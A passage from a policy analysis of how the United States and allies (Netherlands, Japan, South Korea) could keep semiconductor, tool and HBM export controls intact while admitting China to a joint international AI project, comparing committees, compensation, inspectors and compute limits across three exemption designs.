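Even if the allies consented at the start, a ministry could quietly approve more sales two years later. A joint committee could make this harder. The United States and the three allies would show one another every proposed licence for the project and every one for chipmaking tools going to advanced Chinese fabs outside it. Each government could then check whether another country's companies were taking orders that its own companies had refused. That would weaken one of the main reasons to loosen controls, the fear of being the last country to keep them.

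China would belong to the project but not to the committee, which would mostly discuss sales to China. The committee would need a short deadline, perhaps 30 days, after which a government's silence would count as agreement.

An existing group might be able to host the arrangement. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China (EconoTimes, *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, 2026). Japan and Britain joined what appears to be the same agreement (*Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security*, 2026). The group would be suitable only if it also included the Netherlands and South Korea.

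Running the committee would cost governments little, but companies would have to reveal their customers and orders to foreign officials. Tokyo Electron, for example, would reasonably worry that this information might reach its American competitor Applied Materials.

The members might also trade favours, with Washington accepting a Japanese sale because Tokyo had accepted an American one. Washington and Tokyo made a bargain of this kind over computers for China in 1982. The committee would keep the allies together through such bargains, but by letting more equipment through. A fixed limit on the total amount of equipment allowed would help prevent this.

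Governments could go further and require a licence from an international authority. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers this option and finds such arrangements hard to protect against a country that later decides to break them. A committee would have the same weakness, although the other governments would at least notice if one stopped reporting its licences.

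### Relaxing controls on chips but not on tools or memory

Under exemption B, the United States would keep its controls on chipmaking tools and separate HBM stacks. The Dutch and Japanese governments would not have to license tools for one Chinese fab while refusing them to others, so toolmakers could not cite the project's fab as a precedent. South Korea would not need a new law on memory either.

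ASML and Tokyo Electron would bear much of the cost, because they would still have to refuse Chinese orders while Nvidia filled new ones. China would remain dependent on foreign chips and might therefore reject the arrangement. Chinese officials reportedly asked Washington for HBM in 2025, and Beijing later left hundreds of thousands of H200s waiting in Hong Kong. If Beijing would join only in return for memory or tools, Washington would have to give up either the project or the simplest way of protecting allied controls.

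Two other features could limit how much China gained permanently. Hosting the project's computers in a third country would keep the hardware out of China, so exemption A would be enough. The United States could also make its relief reversible by supplying chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their approval, an option Scher and colleagues mention.

### Paying companies that abstain

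Compensation would address the complaint that American companies profit while allied companies give up sales. In the earlier example, which uses invented figures, the Dutch government dropped its control in the weaker case because the costs exceeded the benefits by €200 million a year. If about half of each sale were profit, €400 million a year in extra orders for ASML could close that gap. That is roughly the price of one of its most advanced machines.

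Two of the designs suggest where these orders might come from. MacAskill proposes that the project pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and argues that a huge increase in demand for chips could make up for the sales that suppliers refused. Belfield proposes that the project commit in advance to buying the next generation of chips. But such orders would go to chip designers and TSMC, and would reach ASML only if TSMC bought more machines, so a guarantee meant for toolmakers would have to cover the machines.

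A guarantee to pay for machines would be worth almost nothing to ASML in 2026, because the company already has more orders than it can fill. The guarantee would matter in a slump, when Chinese orders would be most tempting. The project could therefore promise to pay only if ASML's sales fell below an agreed level, which would cost little while the boom lasted.

Washington could use its 25% share of Nvidia's licensed sales to China to compensate foreign companies, such as ASML, for refusing Chinese customers. That share would have come to about $600 million in the quarter to October 2026. Congress would have to approve the spending. If the money came from the project's common budget instead, China would be helping to fund the compensation.

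Payment could also undermine the legal case for the controls. The Dutch government justifies its own control list on grounds of public security, and a company challenging a refused export licence could ask whether the real reason was American money. Other allies would want the same terms, and China could offer more. Guaranteed orders would be easier to defend than cash because the buyer would get something in return, but their purpose would still be obvious.

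### Inspectors from allied countries

An allied government that hears a rumour of diversion may have to rely on what Washington or the companies tell it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume somebody can check how buyers use the goods and detect diversion, but do not provide the means to do either. If Dutch, Japanese and South Korean inspectors worked at project sites, their governments could investigate a rumour themselves before deciding whether to change their controls.

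Scher and colleagues propose that American and Chinese inspectors both approve larger training runs in writing. Allied inspectors could work beside them, but each additional country whose signature was required could also block a run. It might be better to give allied inspectors full access to the records but no power to stop work.

The project would pay the inspectors, but reciprocity would be a bigger drawback than the expense. China would expect to inspect the project's sites in the United States and allied countries, where its inspectors might learn more than the members wanted to share. Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals may be able to cooperate on verification methods at lower risk than in some other areas of AI safety. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which a country could check the aircraft sent to photograph it, or supply one itself. China could likewise examine the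 inspectors' instruments before each inspection.

Successful inspections could create pressure to loosen the controls. If inspectors found nothing wrong for three years, toolmakers would ask why their governments could not license sales to other Chinese fabs under the same supervision. The allies would need to decide in advance whether a good record should lead to more exports.

### A published limit on quantity

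A limit would make it harder for a narrow exemption to grow into an ordinary sales channel. It could also help allied ministers judge how useful their own controls still were. In an earlier example, tool controls removed 60 units of computing power a year from a Chinese supply that would otherwise have been 100. If the project imported *x* units and China could use them for anything, then

share of supply removed = 60 ÷ (100 + *x*)

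The control would still remove half of China's supply with 20 imported units, and 40% with 50. An ally that wanted its control to remove at least half could refuse to support a limit above 20. If inspectors could confirm that the chips were used only for the project, the ally could accept a higher limit.

The limit should count computing power instead of chips, because newer chips each do far more work. It should cover the total installed as well as each year's deliveries, since several small shipments can add up to a large data centre.

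A low limit would force the project to train smaller models or keep most of its computers outside China. MacAskill's much larger training runs would be compatible with a low limit only because the project's data centres would be in the founding countries. Scher and colleagues would go further and let their Council limit total chip production, so that no country could build up enough capacity to leave the agreement and race ahead.

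However, limits tend to rise. Once China had received its full allowance, the project's scientists would have a good technical reason to ask for more, and Nvidia would have a commercial reason to do the same. Any increase should therefore need the same allied consent as the original exemption.

### How the measures suit each exemption

| Measure | A: computing abroad | B: finished chips in China | C: memory and tools too |
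|---|---|---|---|
| Allied consent | Matters mainly in the host country | Not legally required from the three allies, but politically valuable | Dutch and Japanese licences are required anyway |
| Joint committee | Would have little to review | Would review chip orders and watch tool sales outside the project | Would review tools, parts and servicing as well |
| Tools and memory still barred | Yes | Yes | No, by definition |
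| Payment for abstaining | Hardly needed | Most useful, since Nvidia gains and toolmakers do not | Needed mainly by companies that win no project orders |
| Shared inspection | Host country can supervise | Needs access to sites in China | Also needs access to a fab's production records |
| Published limit | Computing time | Computing power sent to China | Machines, parts, memory and chips produced |

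Exemption A needs the fewest safeguards, and the host country could handle most of them. It would also give China the least, so Beijing might see little reason to join.

Exemption B could be compatible with allied controls if the allies agreed to a limit and inspectors could enforce it. The committee would matter more for tool sales to other Chinese fabs than for the project's chips, and a loss of coordination would probably show first in those sales. Washington could leave out compensation while toolmakers had more orders than they could fill, but it would be wise to agree on the terms before orders fell.

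Exemption C would be much harder to contain. A limit on the number of machines would not limit how many chips they made, or for whom. Limiting memory, which every advanced AI processor needs, would work better. Washington could keep its HBM rule and license only as many stacks as the project needed. If it waived the rule altogether, it would have to ask Seoul to restrict SK Hynix and Samsung while lifting its own restrictions.
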